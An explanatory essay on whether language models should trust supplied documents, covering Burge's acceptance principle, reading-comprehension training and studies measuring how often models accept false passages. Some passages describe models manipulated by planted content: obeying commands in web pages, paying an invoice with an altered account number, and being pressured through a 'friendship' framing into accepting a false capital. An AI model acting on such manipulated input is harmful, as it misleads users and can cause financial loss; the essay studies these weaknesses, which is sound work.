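# Should language models believe the documents they are given? Burge's acceptance principle and the effects of reading-comprehension training

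## What does it mean for a language model to believe a document?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. To train the model, a developer runs it over a very large body of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. A trained model can answer many questions from its weights alone, without being given a document. What it can answer this way is its *stored knowledge*. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge, because the weights are also called parameters.

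People often supplement a model's stored knowledge by giving it a contract to summarise, letting it search the web, or connecting it to a company's database. A *supplied document* is any text that enters a model's input as material to use. Models often treat such documents as true, and *default credulity* is a disposition to do so without any sign that the document is reliable. People also believe most of what others tell them, usually without checking, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether they are right to.

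### How a document reaches a model

The simplest way for a document to reach a model is in the user's own message, when someone pastes in a report or attaches a file and adds a question. In other cases, software fetches the text. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a component called the retriever finds documents relevant to a question and another, the reader, produces an answer from them. A model can also call a tool. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, the model writes a message addressed to a program, such as a browser or a code interpreter. The program runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model continues from there.

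However the document reaches the model, it ends up in the same sequence of text as the user's question and the developer's instructions, with labels marking the source of each message. Under OpenAI's scheme, tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model should not obey a command it finds in a web page. This rule covers commands but doesn't settle whether the model should believe a date or price it finds there.

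In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat instructions inside a document as information about the document rather than as commands to obey. It also asks them to use judgement about what to believe. A model might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites.

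Judgement matters most when a document contradicts the knowledge stored in a model's weights. The 2025 paper *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* distinguishes two such situations. In one, the document is irrelevant or misleading and the model would do better to rely on its weights. In the other, the document is accurate and the stored answer is outdated or wrong. The two can look alike to the model during a conversation, because the mismatch alone does not show which answer to drop.

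Contradictions of this kind were common in older models. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tested three open models of the time on questions from five public datasets, without any document, and compared each answer with the document belonging to its question. The share of answers that conflicted with the document ranged from 14%, for Mixtral-8x7B on a dataset called SearchQA, to 82%, for the smaller Llama2-7B on questions about news articles. The documents were real and unaltered, so in most of these cases the model was presumably wrong and would have done better to defer to the document. Mixtral, the largest of the three, had the fewest conflicts on every dataset, which suggests that current models would have fewer still. Conflicts cannot disappear altogether, because events continue after a model's training ends.

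### Germany and Taiwan

Longpre and colleagues produced conflicts on purpose. They took questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, found a passage containing that answer, and replaced every occurrence of the answer with something else. One of the questions was whom the United States fought in World War I. In the original passage, the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan".

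A model that reads the altered passage might answer, "The passage says Taiwan." This is *reporting*, because the model conveys what is written without asserting that it is true. It might instead answer "Taiwan" as a fact about the war, which is *accepting*. Or it might ignore the passage and answer "Germany" from stored knowledge.

In the 2021 paper's illustration, the passage said "Taiwan", but the model answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues treated this as a failure because they wanted systems to read the text in front of them and so keep up with a changing world. A student writing an essay on the war would call the same answer correct. A model could also report the text and correct it by answering, "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany", which is probably the most helpful reply for most users.

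Whether an answer reports a document's claim or accepts it depends on the question as well as the wording of the answer. If the user asks, "According to the passage, whom did the United States fight?", the answer "Taiwan" only reports what the passage says. Similarly, a pupil who writes "Taiwan" in a reading test expresses no opinion about what happened in 1917. This makes credulity harder to measure. Researchers can count how often a model gives the document's answer when that answer conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, a quantity that may be called *context reliance*. But the count may be high either because the model accepts what it reads or because it treats every question that comes with a passage as a question about the passage.

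Actions are less ambiguous than statements. Suppose a model with access to a company's payment system reads an invoice on which someone has altered the account number. If the model sends the money, it has accepted the invoice, even if it would have worded a summary of it carefully.

### Belief in a working sense

A model accepts a sentence on a particular occasion, while "belief" suggests something steadier. For questions about documents, it is enough to say that a model believes something if it has a stable disposition to answer and act as if that thing were true. A model that believed the altered passage would still answer "Taiwan" if the question were reworded. It would also draw conclusions from the error, answering "Asia" when asked which continent America's enemy was on. A model that answers "Taiwan" but two questions later describes American troops fighting the German army in France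 has accepted a sentence without believing it in this sense.

Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models learn throughout training to predict tokens, any beliefs they might have are about statistical correlations between tokens. Tokens are the small pieces into which software divides text. On this view, a model that outputs "Taiwan" has no belief about what the word refers to, and so none about the place.

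Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave that dispute aside and test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. They used three settings: deciding whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, working out who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

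For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The patient data and game transcripts were part of the prompt, so the result is directly relevant to opinions that a model forms from material it is given, although the test did not examine conflicts between that material and the model's stored knowledge. A sceptic can accept that the number predicts behaviour and still deny that it is a belief.

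Stability is a matter of degree, and models can be talked out of even very familiar facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) counts a model as believing a proposition if it endorses the proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, though the paper also leaves open whether models really have beliefs. The researchers pressed models to give up commitments, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain, without offering evidence against them. In some conversations they first got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, and the model then accepted that the capital was Barcelona. Some newer models resisted for longer. The published conversations are illustrations and do not show how often such pressure works, but they are a reason not to infer too much from a single answer, whether "Germany" or "Taiwan".

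A belief that comes from a document is also temporary. Reading does not change a model's weights, so the altered passage normally affects its answers only while the passage remains in the input. In a fresh conversation the same model will answer "Germany" again. Smolin and Wilder distinguish between the base model and an instance of it, which is the base model together with the particular text it is working from. Asking whether a model believes a document is asking about an instance in this sense. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shifted enough as it reasoned through a case to make the distinction useful in some circumstances.

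### The suspected origin of the habit

In a reading comprehension task, a model receives a passage and a question and must answer from the passage. *Gold-context data* are training examples in which the passage is known to contain the correct answer. Because the passage's answer is always correct in these examples, a model can't learn from them that a passage may be wrong. Researchers therefore suspect that this training encourages default credulity, and experiments by Longpre and colleagues lend the suspicion some support.

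Explaining where a habit came from does not settle whether it is a good one. A natural place to look for an answer is the philosophy of *testimony*. Philosophers use the term for any case of learning something from what another person says or writes, not just in court. Someone who missed last night's match and hears from a friend that the home team won has learned the result by testimony.

### Two rules for believing what one is told

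The American philosopher Tyler Burge uses the word *entitlement* for a warrant that a believer has without needing to know or state the reasons behind it. For example, a woman who remembers having toast for breakfast is entitled to believe that she had toast, though she has probably never considered why memory deserves to be trusted and might struggle to explain it. Burge holds that people have a similar entitlement to believe what others tell them.

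A person can lose an entitlement to a belief by acquiring a *defeater*, a reason that takes away the belief's warrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a patient whose optometrist warns her that her sight will be unreliable for a few hours after an examination. On the way home she sees what looks like a puppy in a field. She would normally be entitled to believe that it is a puppy, but the warning removes that entitlement. A defeater can do this even when it is mistaken. In the example, the effect has already worn off and the patient's sight is perfectly good, but the warning still counts against her belief because she has no way of knowing that it is out of date.

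Under Burge's *acceptance principle*, one may accept what is presented as true and is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) sets out this principle and then questions it. Philosophers known as reductionists instead defend the *positive-reasons requirement*, under which a hearer needs independent reasons to think a source reliable before believing it. Independent reasons are ones that do not ultimately rest on more testimony.

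Both rules require a hearer to withhold belief when there is an undefeated defeater, and both allow the hearer to believe a friend who has long reported scores correctly. But if a stranger says the home team won, and nothing counts for or against him, the acceptance principle permits belief and the positive-reasons requirement forbids it.

Neither rule would let a model accept "Taiwan" in the altered passage about the war if it has firm stored knowledge that the United States fought Germany, because that knowledge is a strong reason to reject the claim. Documents are harder to judge when the model has no stored knowledge of what they report, such as last night's score, the balance of a user's account or the sales figures in a spreadsheet. People also have most reason to supply these documents, because the model could not answer without them. Anthropic's guidance appears to lean towards different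 rules for different sources. Trusting an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault follows the form of the acceptance principle, while scepticism towards low-quality websites is closer to the demand for positive reasons.

Burge writes about people, and he argues for his principle a priori, without relying on surveys of how often speakers tell the truth. A language model's readiness to accept what a document says may come from reading-comprehension exercises in which the passage always contained the right answer. If so, is acceptance still a good rule for the documents that models receive now?

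## How does training on reading comprehension teach a model to trust the text?

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, a well-known collection of reading-comprehension exercises for machines, from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read paragraphs from the articles, wrote up to five questions about each one and highlighted the words that answered them. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

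The workers had to highlight their answers in the paragraph, so they could not answer from their own knowledge. The articles came from the 10,000 that ranked highest in English Wikipedia, so most of the content is presumably true. But if a paragraph contained an error and a worker highlighted it, the error would have become the correct answer.

To train a language model on the precipitation example, a developer gives it the paragraph and the question and computes the probability that it assigns to the answer "gravity". The *loss*, which measures how far the model is from the desired answer, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "gravity" a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39. At 90% it is about 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. The training software then changes the model's weights slightly to lower the loss and goes on to further examples.

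An answer of several tokens has a loss for each token, and the software adds them up. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, use a loss of this kind. For a single example it is

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | i, c, t₍<ₖ₎)

Here *i* is the question or instruction, *c* is the passage, tₖ is the *k*-th token of the answer, and t₍<ₖ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The sum covers only the answer, so the model can use the passage to predict the answer but never has to predict the passage itself. No term depends on whether the passage is true.

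### Two rules with the same loss

A model could reach a low loss on SQuAD by always giving the passage's answer or by always giving the true answer. Both rules produce "gravity" on the precipitation question, and they agree on every other question in gold-context data, because the passage's answer is always correct there. The two rules therefore have exactly the same loss, and more data of the same kind cannot make a model switch from one to the other. They would give different answers only on a passage like the altered one about World War I, in which "Taiwan" has replaced "Germany".

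Some simple arithmetic makes the point more precise. Suppose that the passage's answer is the training target in a share *q* of the examples. In the rest, the passage is false and the target is the truth. Suppose also that nothing in the input, and nothing the model knows, helps it to tell the good passages from the bad. It then has to give the passage's answer the same probability, *p*, in both cases. If all the remaining probability happens to fall on the true answer, the average loss is

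L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Having to spread the remaining probability over several guesses raises the loss but doesn't change the best value of *p*. The loss-minimising model therefore gives the passage's answer exactly as often as that answer was the target in training.

In gold-context data *q* is 1, and the loss keeps falling until the model gives the passage's answer 100% of the time. If a tenth of the passages are false and the target is the true answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives the passage's answer 90% of the time, with an average of about 0.33. A model that stayed at 99% would have an average loss of about 0.47, because its loss on each false passage would be much higher.

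The fall from 100% to 90% might change very little in practice, because many systems output the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Such a system would still give the passage's answer every time. Its lower confidence would help only if a developer used it, for instance by having the system decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold.

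A model can judge which text to trust much better if the input contains a cue to reliability. In an experiment from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers placed definitions of variables before questions about those variables. Some definitions were consistent with the correct answers and others were not, and a cue distinguished the two kinds. After training, the model relied on definitions that resembled the consistent kind and ignored those that resembled the inconsistent kind, even for variables it had not seen before. Developers can use the same principle to train models to spot false documents.

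A model can also use its stored knowledge as a cue to whether a passage is true. Suppose that a tenth of the passages are false, as before, and that the model's stored answers are right 80% of the time, whether or not the passage is true. Out of 1,000 questions, 180 will have a true passage and a wrong stored answer, 80 will have a false passage and a right stored answer, and 20 will have both wrong. If the two wrong answers always differ, the passage and the stored answer conflict in all 280 cases, and the passage is right in 180 of them, or 64%. A model trained on such data would learn to give the passage's answer in about that share of conflicts. If its stored answers were right 95% of the time, the figure would drop to 31%.

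On mixed data, where some passages are wrong, a model with more accurate stored answers learns to defer to the text less. On gold-context data, where the passage always supports the correct answer, a stored answer can conflict with the passage only when the stored answer is wrong. The passage is therefore right in 100% of conflicts, however accurate the model's stored answers are overall, and every conflict trains the model to drop its own answer.

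### Why reading is the easier rule

Since the loss does not favour either rule, a model's behaviour on a false passage depends on which rule is easier to learn. Copying from the passage works for any question, even one the model has no stored knowledge about. To give the true answer when the passage is false, the model must already know the fact and recognise the mistake.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, offer a mathematical account of why reading can replace storing. They define Iₖ(ρ) as the smallest amount of information about a task that a model must hold in its weights to keep its expected error at or below a level ρ, when it can read *k* tokens of context. They then prove that, for a longer context of *m* tokens that includes the shorter one,

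Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ)

The proof relies on the fact that a model given extra text can always ignore it, so the extra text never increases the amount the model has to store and may reduce it.

This shows that a model could manage with less stored knowledge, but not that training will make it do so. To see when training has this effect, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the input. They then replaced the examples with ones that followed a wrong rule. On simple operations on bits and strings, models trained with more examples depended on them more and so made more mistakes. The number of examples made no difference on arithmetic with remainders and almost none on a letter-shifting cipher. The average size of the weight changes that training called for fell only on the bit and string tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that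 models come to depend on the input when reading it is easier than learning the rule.

Copying a stated answer out of a paragraph is probably among the easiest solutions available, so one would expect the same dependence there.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) criticised the original SQuAD because every passage was guaranteed to contain a correct answer. A model only had to pick the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported them. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. In the training set, these make up 43,498 of the 130,319 questions, or about one in three.

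The added questions are designed to tempt readers into wrong answers. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales and, in the same sentence, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph does not give, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". Another passage compares some figures with the sea-level projection in a Third Assessment Report, and the question asks about the projection in the fourth. In both cases the right response is to abstain. The best system at the time scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people.

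These questions teach a model to notice when an answer is missing, not when it is false. A question counts as answerable if the paragraph supports an answer, whether or not that answer is true, and the supported answer is always the target. The altered passage about World War I supports "Taiwan", so that would be the correct response under the rules of SQuAD 2.0.

According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, work on two other datasets of the period, TriviaQA and NewsQA, turned up questions that the accompanying document did not answer, but the final versions left them out.

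### An early test

Longpre and colleagues ran an early test of how the passages used in training affect a model's response to a false passage. They mainly trained T5, a language model from Google, on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. For each training question, a search component supplied one passage, which did not always contain the answer. After training, the researchers gave the model altered passages like the one about Taiwan. They considered only questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

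Their main measure is the *memorization ratio*:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer ("Germany") and pₛ the share in which it gives the substitute ("Taiwan"). If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. A low ratio means that the model relies heavily on the context. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, although T5 gave many of them.

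Longpre and colleagues tested whether better training passages make a model more trusting by replacing the top search result with lower-ranked passages, which contain the correct answer less often. The less often the passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio was after training. Training on gold passages reduced the ratio, and the researchers think this is because the model comes to expect every passage to contain the answer.

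The direction of this effect fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment differs in that the poor passages mostly lacked the answer rather than stating a false one, so the model was learning that passages can be useless. It also had to memorize more answers to lower its loss, so it probably began the test with firmer stored knowledge. The higher ratio could come from less trust, more knowledge or both.

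The researchers also trained extractive readers, which can only select words from the passage, on gold passages and tested them. The ratio was close to zero, but this is weak evidence of trust because every occurrence of the original answer had been removed from the passage, leaving an extractive reader almost no way to give it. These readers still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on questions about news articles.

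T5 accepted some substitutions more readily than others. When the researchers replaced a date or number with the name of a person, place or organisation, which usually made the passage absurd, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A model can apparently use implausibility as a cue without being trained to do so.

To reduce reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues also trained a model on substituted passages. For every training passage that contained the answer, they added a copy with the answer replaced and made the replacement the target. The model then has a lower loss if it answers "Taiwan". Unlike gold-context data, these examples distinguish the rule of giving the passage's answer from the rule of giving the true one, and they favour the first.

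The added copies amounted to only a quarter of the original training set, but they reduced the memorization ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on altered passages from the Natural Questions training set. On altered passages from NewsQA, which the researchers used here only for testing, the ratio dropped from 9.3% to 0.6%.

Greater deference helped the model when the material was new and the passages were true. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA and from 32.9% to 40.0% on Natural Questions items whose answers had not appeared in training, but it fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions.

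In the same experiments, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from below 15% for the smallest T5 model to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion weights. This gave some reason in 2021 to expect that larger models would ignore passages more often. Much larger models have since appeared, but *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that a false passage alone changed a correct answer to the wrong one it supported in 75.4% of cases.

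### The same models tuned with and without passages

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of training passages more directly. They studied instruction tuning, a stage in which developers take a model that can already predict text and train it on requests paired with good responses. Using a set of 29,000 examples, they tuned one copy of each base model with relevant passages and another without.

They then tested both copies on NQ-Conflict, a set of questions with passages that support a false answer. The figures show how often each copy gave that answer.

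| Base model | Tuned without passages | Tuned with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (added weights only) | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (added weights only) | 65.2% | 83.1% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. For the two largest models, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which takes less computation. The effect was no smaller in these models.

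Lee and colleagues count agreement with the false passage as success because they want models whose answers follow the supplied text. If the goal is true answers, the same percentages are error rates. The researchers warn that a model with this ability may also rely on incorrect or harmful documents and so amplify misinformation. They suggest filtering documents before the model receives them.

The copies tuned without passages also gave the false answer more than half the time, so tuning with passages cannot be the only source of the behaviour. The table also does not show how the base models behaved before tuning. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can come to rely less on context during instruction tuning without documents. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the copies tuned without passages came to rely less on context.

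The models also differed in their *attention weights*, which measure how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text when it produces a token. In the copy of Llama 3.1 tuned with passages, the supplied passage received the largest weight for 60.6% of the tokens in an answer. The figure was 23.6% in the copy tuned without passages, which attended mostly to what it had already written.

The researchers also measured how similar each copy's hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer, were with and without the passage in the input. A similarity of 1 would mean that the passage left their pattern unchanged. The average was 0.83 for the copy tuned without passages and 0.55 for the copy tuned with them, so the passage affected the second copy's processing much more. Neither measurement can show whether a model accepts what a passage says or only reports it, because both require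 reading the passage closely.

The copies tuned with passages did worse when they had to answer without one. Lee and colleagues suspected that these copies had stored less of the training material in their weights, and tested this by tuning models on deliberately false material. The copy trained only on false answers memorised more of the falsehoods and lost more of its earlier knowledge than the copy also trained on false passages supporting those answers. Training with passages seems to change how a model treats a document more than it changes the answers it gives without one.

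Computing the loss on the answer alone also mattered. When Lee and colleagues included the passage in the loss, so that Llama 3.1 had to predict the passage as well, its score on NQ-Conflict fell from 72.3% to 47.0%, below the 60.7% it reached after tuning without any passages. They suggest that a model trained this way has to store the passages in its weights and so learns less about using them. Llama 3.1's average score across eleven reading tests also fell, from 61.5 to 55.9, so part of the drop on NQ-Conflict may reflect poorer reading.

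### Scoring against the truth

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. They counted only true answers as correct. Every training question came with eight documents. To vary the documents' relevance, the researchers took none, four or all eight from the same field as the question.

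At test time, the models received documents that supported the correct answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents. The models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents supported the correct answer, but significantly worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none. Whether the training improved accuracy overall would therefore depend on how often the documents were right. The experiment varied the relevance of the training documents but not the share that were false, so it does not test the step from 100% to 90% in the arithmetic above.

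In three of the smaller models, Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained one type of component at a time. Attention modules carry information from one part of the input to another, while researchers often associate feed-forward modules with stored facts. Models with only their attention modules trained were better at using supporting documents but more easily misled by conflicting ones. Those with only their feed-forward modules trained did better without documents and lost less accuracy when the documents were wrong. This is stronger evidence than a measurement of attention weights because the researchers changed the components and observed the effect on the answers.

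Reading-comprehension exercises usually come after a model's main training, but the same effect can arise earlier. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and results into ordinary documents and trained models on them from scratch. As in Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the loss excluded the supplied text. The researchers then edited some evidence to support a false answer, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's birth year. The edited evidence shifted these models towards the false answer more than it did comparison models trained with about the same amount of computing power.

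In one version, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the search results with summaries of the document that the model was learning to predict, so the supplied text contained the fact that the query was meant to find. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new documents, the model trained with summaries reached a perplexity of 5.03 when given such summaries, compared with 7.44 for a model trained and tested with ordinary search results. Without any supplied text, the summary-trained model's perplexity was 10.17 and the search-trained model's was 7.96. When both models used results from their own searches, the summary-trained model reached 10.07, hardly better than with no text, while the search-trained model reached 7.78.

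## How much of the credulity of present models comes from that training?

Training on supplied passages can raise a model's context reliance, but the rise doesn't always last. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested open models repeatedly while tuning them on general collections of instructions and responses. Llama 2 7B's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% during tuning on the TULU collection, then fell to around 35%. They saw the same rise and fall in Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B, and with two other collections, Alpaca and UltraChat.

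Goyal and colleagues wrote their own conflict tests because software that swaps names in a passage often misses some mentions of the original answer. One test used biographies of 500 real people with altered details, and another used 400 questions about invented world events. A third had no passage, only an instruction to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". On the invented events, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to decline.

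The model's average score on standard tests, including SQuAD, kept improving long after its context reliance had begun to fall, so it was not getting worse at reading. Context reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation. Explicitly telling the model to prioritize the passage did not prevent the fall.

The researchers then used Alpaca to test two simple explanations for the fall in context reliance. The first was that the model had memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the test passages. They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on passages with false capitals, such as Lyon for France, but context reliance still fell. The second was that too few examples came with a text to read. Context reliance still fell when they kept only the examples that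 did, about 30% of the total.

After a certain point, even training on more data from SQuAD, whose passages contain the correct answers, made the model less likely to give the passage's answer.

### Examples that need the passage

Goyal and colleagues explain the fall by dividing the training examples into two kinds. In a *context-critical* example, the model needs the passage to answer the question. If a passage mentions that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument she played, no model could know the answer beforehand. In the other kind, the model can answer without reading the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, for example, a model may already know that he played the violin.

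To separate the two, the researchers measured how well the model predicted each answer with the passage removed. They discarded the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without it and tuned the model on the rest. Context reliance then barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall at all on SQuAD.

A model trained on gold-context data could therefore learn to always give the passage's answer, to always give the true answer, or to read some answers and remember others. For example, it could read the passage about Emmy, recall the fact about Einstein, and have a low loss on both. Only a false passage about Einstein would show which method it was using.

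### Why trust rises first and falls later

How much an example changes the weights depends on how badly the model does on it. If *p* is the probability of the correct answer and the loss is −ln *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score is *p* − 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untuned model gives the right answer about Emmy a probability of 5% and the right answer about Einstein 60%. The slopes have sizes 0.95 and 0.40, so Emmy's example has more influence, and it favours reading. Once the model has learned to read, the probabilities might be 98% and 90%. The slopes then have sizes 0.02 and 0.10, so Einstein's example has more influence.

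Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with a single layer. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", where "Bangkok" stands for the passage and the other two for the question. The score of each possible answer is a weighted sum:

score = a₁v(Bangkok) + a₂v(Thailand) + a₃v(capital)

The attention weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to one, and v(Bangkok) is the support that the token "Bangkok" gives to the answer in question. The model can reach the correct answer, "Bangkok", by attending to the passage, or by attending to "Thailand", because it learned Thailand's capital in pretraining.

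Their Proposition 1 assumes that at least half of the training examples are context-critical and that training changes only the attention weights. At the first step, the context-critical examples have the highest loss and move attention towards the passage. By the next step their loss has dropped, and most of the remaining gradient comes from examples like the one about Thailand. The proof assumes that in these examples the subject predicts the answer better than the passage does, so attention moves back to the subject.

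Suppose a test passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand. The probability of "Chiang Mai" relative to "Bangkok" rises after the first step of tuning and falls after the second. Two further results suggest the effect is stronger in practice. Adding questions without passages to the training data moves attention towards the subject from the start. And if training can also change the weights that store facts, the model begins to memorise the answers to context-critical examples and can then answer them without the passages.

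The proof covers two steps in a very small model. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the passage did rise and fall during tuning on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers. The filtering experiment is better evidence because the fall disappeared when they changed the data.

Training on gold passages therefore increases a model's trust in documents mainly when the model could not already answer the question. A model that has already learned most of Wikipedia should gain less trust from SQuAD than one that has not, but it would still learn to rely on the text from invoices, private letters and last week's news. Such a model would probably accept the sales figures in a spreadsheet and reject "Taiwan" in the passage about World War I.

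This is consistent with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which models tuned with passages accepted more false answers than models tuned without them. They compared the models after tuning had finished, when a model's reliance on passages could have fallen from its peak and still be higher than that of a model tuned without them.

### The effect of the chat format

The *chat template*, a set of markers showing which parts of the input come from the user and which from the assistant, also affects how a model uses a text. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a park inside a long, irrelevant text and asked eight open models to find it, before and after instruction tuning. Most made more errors after tuning. But the tuned models did much better without the template, and some beat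 their untuned versions. Llama 2 13B recovered 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

The models could evidently still find things in a text after tuning. When the template was present, they paid less attention to the user's words and more to the assistant's. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from tuning examples the model could answer without the user's text. By their attention-based measure, only 10% of the responses in ShareGPT, a popular collection, depended heavily on that text. The highest share among the three collections they examined was 23%.

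They then marked the requests that depended on the user's text with a special token, tuned models on the marked data, and included the token again at test time. For Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT, recovery of the hidden sentence rose from 33.8% to 70.1%.

This test measures whether a model can find a sentence that doesn't contradict what it knows, so a model could do well on it and still doubt everything it read. But the results match Goyal and colleagues' finding that ordinary tuning data contained many examples a model can answer from memory, and that these examples teach it to neglect the supplied text. On this evidence alone, one might expect chat models to tend to stick to what they already know.

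### How readily do models accept false documents?

Early studies disagreed about this, partly because they used different kinds of document. In a 2024 paper, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent false evidence. One passage named Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official website. Models changed their answers more often for a single realistic document like this than they had for passages with swapped names. When only some of the evidence supported the stored answer, the models tended to keep that answer, a pattern that *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes as a strong confirmation bias.

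Models of that period rarely kept a wrong answer when a real document contradicted it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tested cases where the document was right and the model's stored answer was wrong. The three main models kept their stored answer in 0.1 to 6.2% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. They were more likely to keep it if it also appeared in the document. In one example, a model had named Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document listed her as a guest of the headliner, Coldplay. The prompts asked for an answer taken directly from the text, so the low figures reflect instruction-following as well as trust.

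How newer models respond to a passage also depends heavily on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what a model consistently believed, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that belief. For example, if a model believed that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party. When the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, the contradictions made little difference.

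The passage's plausibility and its agreement with the model's own answer mattered much more when the researchers told the model to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall rates but not their order. GPT-5.2 also had trouble when told to use only the passage, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its own answer.

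The 33.7% figure shows that a plausible passage can override an instruction to ignore it. It does not show that GPT-5.2 believed falsehoods two-thirds of the time. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one acceptable answer and took the plausible passages from the original datasets, so some of the passages that contradicted the model were defensible.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one plainly false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions about films, books and people. In a second condition, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, before it saw the false sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the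 false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

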